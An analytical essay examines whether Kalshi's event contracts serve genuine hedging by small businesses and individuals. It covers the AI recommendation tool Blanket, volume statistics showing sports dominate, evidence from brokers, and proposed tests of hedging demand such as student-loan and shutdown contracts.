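Most small-business owners don't have time to work out which contract matches their risk. Blanket, which opened to the public in August 2026, tries to do it for them. A user describes a worry in plain English, and in about 30 seconds an AI system suggests Kalshi markets that might offset it. Blanket can't place trades, so users have to buy the contracts on Kalshi. Lauris Zminsky, an economist in London, built and owns Blanket. He doesn't work for Kalshi but has worked closely with its staff, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Kalshi partners with Blanket to help small businesses hedge against risk*.

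One example on the site is a small trucking company in Denver that could lose $50,000 if diesel prices spike. Kalshi had no suitable diesel contract, so Blanket suggested one on crude oil, costing $7,605 for a payout of $45,000, and warned that it wouldn't track the company's actual fuel bill. If oil and diesel both spike, the company loses $12,605 instead of $50,000. But if diesel spikes because a refinery breaks down, while oil stays cheap, the company loses $57,605, so the basis risk is large enough to matter to a small firm.

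Blanket also tells users when it can't find a suitable contract, and it keeps a public list of missing markets, including cover for bad weather, borrowing costs, materials and exchange rates. Other users can click a button to say they face the same risk. This is useful to an exchange looking for ideas, but clicking doesn't commit anyone to buying, and Frederick and colleagues' experiments suggest that people say they would pay for hedges without thinking much about the odds. A better measure of demand would be how many users buy a suggested contract, and how many of those buy again after it expires worthless.

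Zminsky had earlier taken a less reassuring position, writing in a 2025 essay on designing markets as games that "speculation is the feature." He told Lichtenberg that the essay had nothing to do with Blanket and that he had moved away from those ideas. A tool that recommends a contract of the right size could make hedging much easier, but it also sends people who want to hedge a single risk to an exchange that mostly sells football contracts.

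### Hedging as advertising

Kalshi has good reasons to publicise these stories, because it earns fees on the trades and hedging is its main answer to critics who call it a gambling company. Trades by sports bars are especially helpful, since the CFTC's new rule lets the agency count hedging in a sports contract's favour. According to FitzGerald, Benjamin Schiffrin of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that a bar's promotion turns a contract on the home team into a financial derivative.

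Founders of prediction-market companies make the same pitch to individuals, offering a hedge against inflation or a government shutdown. Michigan Public (2026) reports that sceptics call this pitch self-serving. Some of the coverage also comes from outlets with a commercial tie to the exchange Kalshi. CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* discloses that Kalshi sponsors CBS News.

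The trades seem to be real. Kalshi has records of them, and it announced The Jeffrey's hedge before the game, when the bar might easily have lost. But winning hedges are more likely to be publicized. Kalshi told *Fortune* about the Dodgers trade after it had paid out, and a business whose hedge expired worthless has little reason to call a reporter. The published examples are therefore almost no evidence of what hedgers lose on average.

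### What the totals show

Sports contracts and parlays made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before 20 November 2026. Financial and economic contracts together made up less than 1%, according to figures in Chernikova. Weather is also small but growing fast. Kalshi's climate and weather markets were on pace for $1.1 billion of trading a year, according to Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co. on Markets*.

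Institutions traded $26.3 billion on Kalshi in October, up from $622.7 million in April. The exchange counted 822 institutional accounts, 242 of which traded more than $1 million a month. These figures exclude market makers. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist who studies prediction markets, told Chernikova that institutions fall into three groups. Some make markets, some take the other side of parlays, and some trade against small traders' mistakes, such as overpaying for longshots. None of these groups trades mainly to hedge.

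Small businesses traded far less than institutions. If each of the 200 that Kalshi counted had made a trade as big as the Dodgers one, with a face value of about $120,000, together they would have traded $24 million, less than a thousandth of the institutional volume in October.

However, volume understates hedging. A ski worker who buys 2,000 contracts in September and holds them adds 2,000 to the season's volume. A speculator who buys 1,000 contracts and sells them again each day for 90 days adds 180,000, and may never hold a position overnight. The number of contracts people hold for weeks or months would be a better measure of hedging, though it would also include speculators who hold for that long. Even with these totals, hedgers could be a large group only if they traded very little.

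Brokers who arrange large private trades offer some direct evidence. Greenlight Commodities, the Houston firm involved in the Osasuna trade, first pitched event contracts to its power and gas clients and expected a few to make small trial trades, but none did. Its first deal came from a hedge fund run by a friend of John Conlon, one of its directors, and concerned California's auction of carbon permits. Greenlight has since arranged trades between $25,000 and $7 million, and had about five active parties when Chernikova spoke to Conlon. He said every trade so far had been a "bona fide hedge", but the firm generally doesn't know what else its clients own, so it can't check. Almost all of October's institutional volume came through the ordinary order book, not through private deals like these.

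How much users win or lose doesn't reveal their motives either. The median user of a prediction market lost 8% between July 2025 and March 2026, compared with 5% for customers of legal sportsbooks, according to research by Citizens Financial Group that FitzGerald cites. Nearly all insurance, including ordinary home insurance, has a negative expected return, though FitzGerald calls this unusual. An 8% loss might therefore come from people hedging at a fair price or from people losing bets on football.

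### Individuals

There is the least evidence about the people this kind of hedging is supposed to help. The named hedgers of 2026 include a cinema chain, a bar, an ice-cream shop, a goat herder and a property manager. Documented cases of individuals protecting their own wages or household bills, with both the stake and the result recorded, are much harder to find.

According to Podcast Digest's summary, *Kalshi CEO Tarek Mansour on The Case for Prediction Markets*, Mansour mentioned people hedging against hurricanes in the Florida Keys, where insurers have pulled out, and against the failure of President Biden's plan to forgive student loans. The summary gives no names or amounts, so it is weak evidence that many people did this.

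The student-loan example may be the best personal hedge anyone has suggested. The plan would have cancelled up to $10,000 for most eligible borrowers, and up to $20,000 for those who had received a federal grant for low-income students. Borrowers who qualified knew how much they stood to lose if the Supreme Court struck it down, as it did in June 2023. A contract on the ruling would have matched that loss almost exactly. Ordinary borrowers had no inside knowledge of the decision and couldn't influence it, and millions of people faced the same risk. If few borrowers hedged even this risk, poor contract design would be a weak explanation.

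Government shutdowns are another good test. A cleaner who works for a federal contractor can lose weeks of pay and, unlike a federal employee, often has no right to recover it. Shutdown contracts attract plenty of speculators, so a small buyer should be able to trade at a reasonable price. Markets that appeal mainly to hedgers have done much worse, as Gouker found with Mt. Bachelor's opening date. The email advertising that market didn't explain how to post an offer and wait for a seller, which a first-time hedger would need to know.

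Asking customers why they trade would help, but people may prefer to say they are hedging when they are betting. Kalshi could learn more from its existing records. Because it checks customers' identities, it could see what share of the people who bought "no" on an early opening at Mt. Bachelor live near the mountain, and compare that with the share of local buyers in a resort-opening contract that has no obvious personal use to them. It could also see whether buyers held their contracts or traded in and out. Neither pattern would prove a motive, but a cluster of people in Bend who bought small amounts and held them would be much better evidence of hedging than another example of a bar with a promotion.

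Kalshi's concert cover and its square-kilometre weather contracts could provide that evidence. Both are closer to what an individual might need than anything HedgeStreet sold, but by early December they had not been open long enough to show whether people would use them, or buy again after a contract expired worthless.
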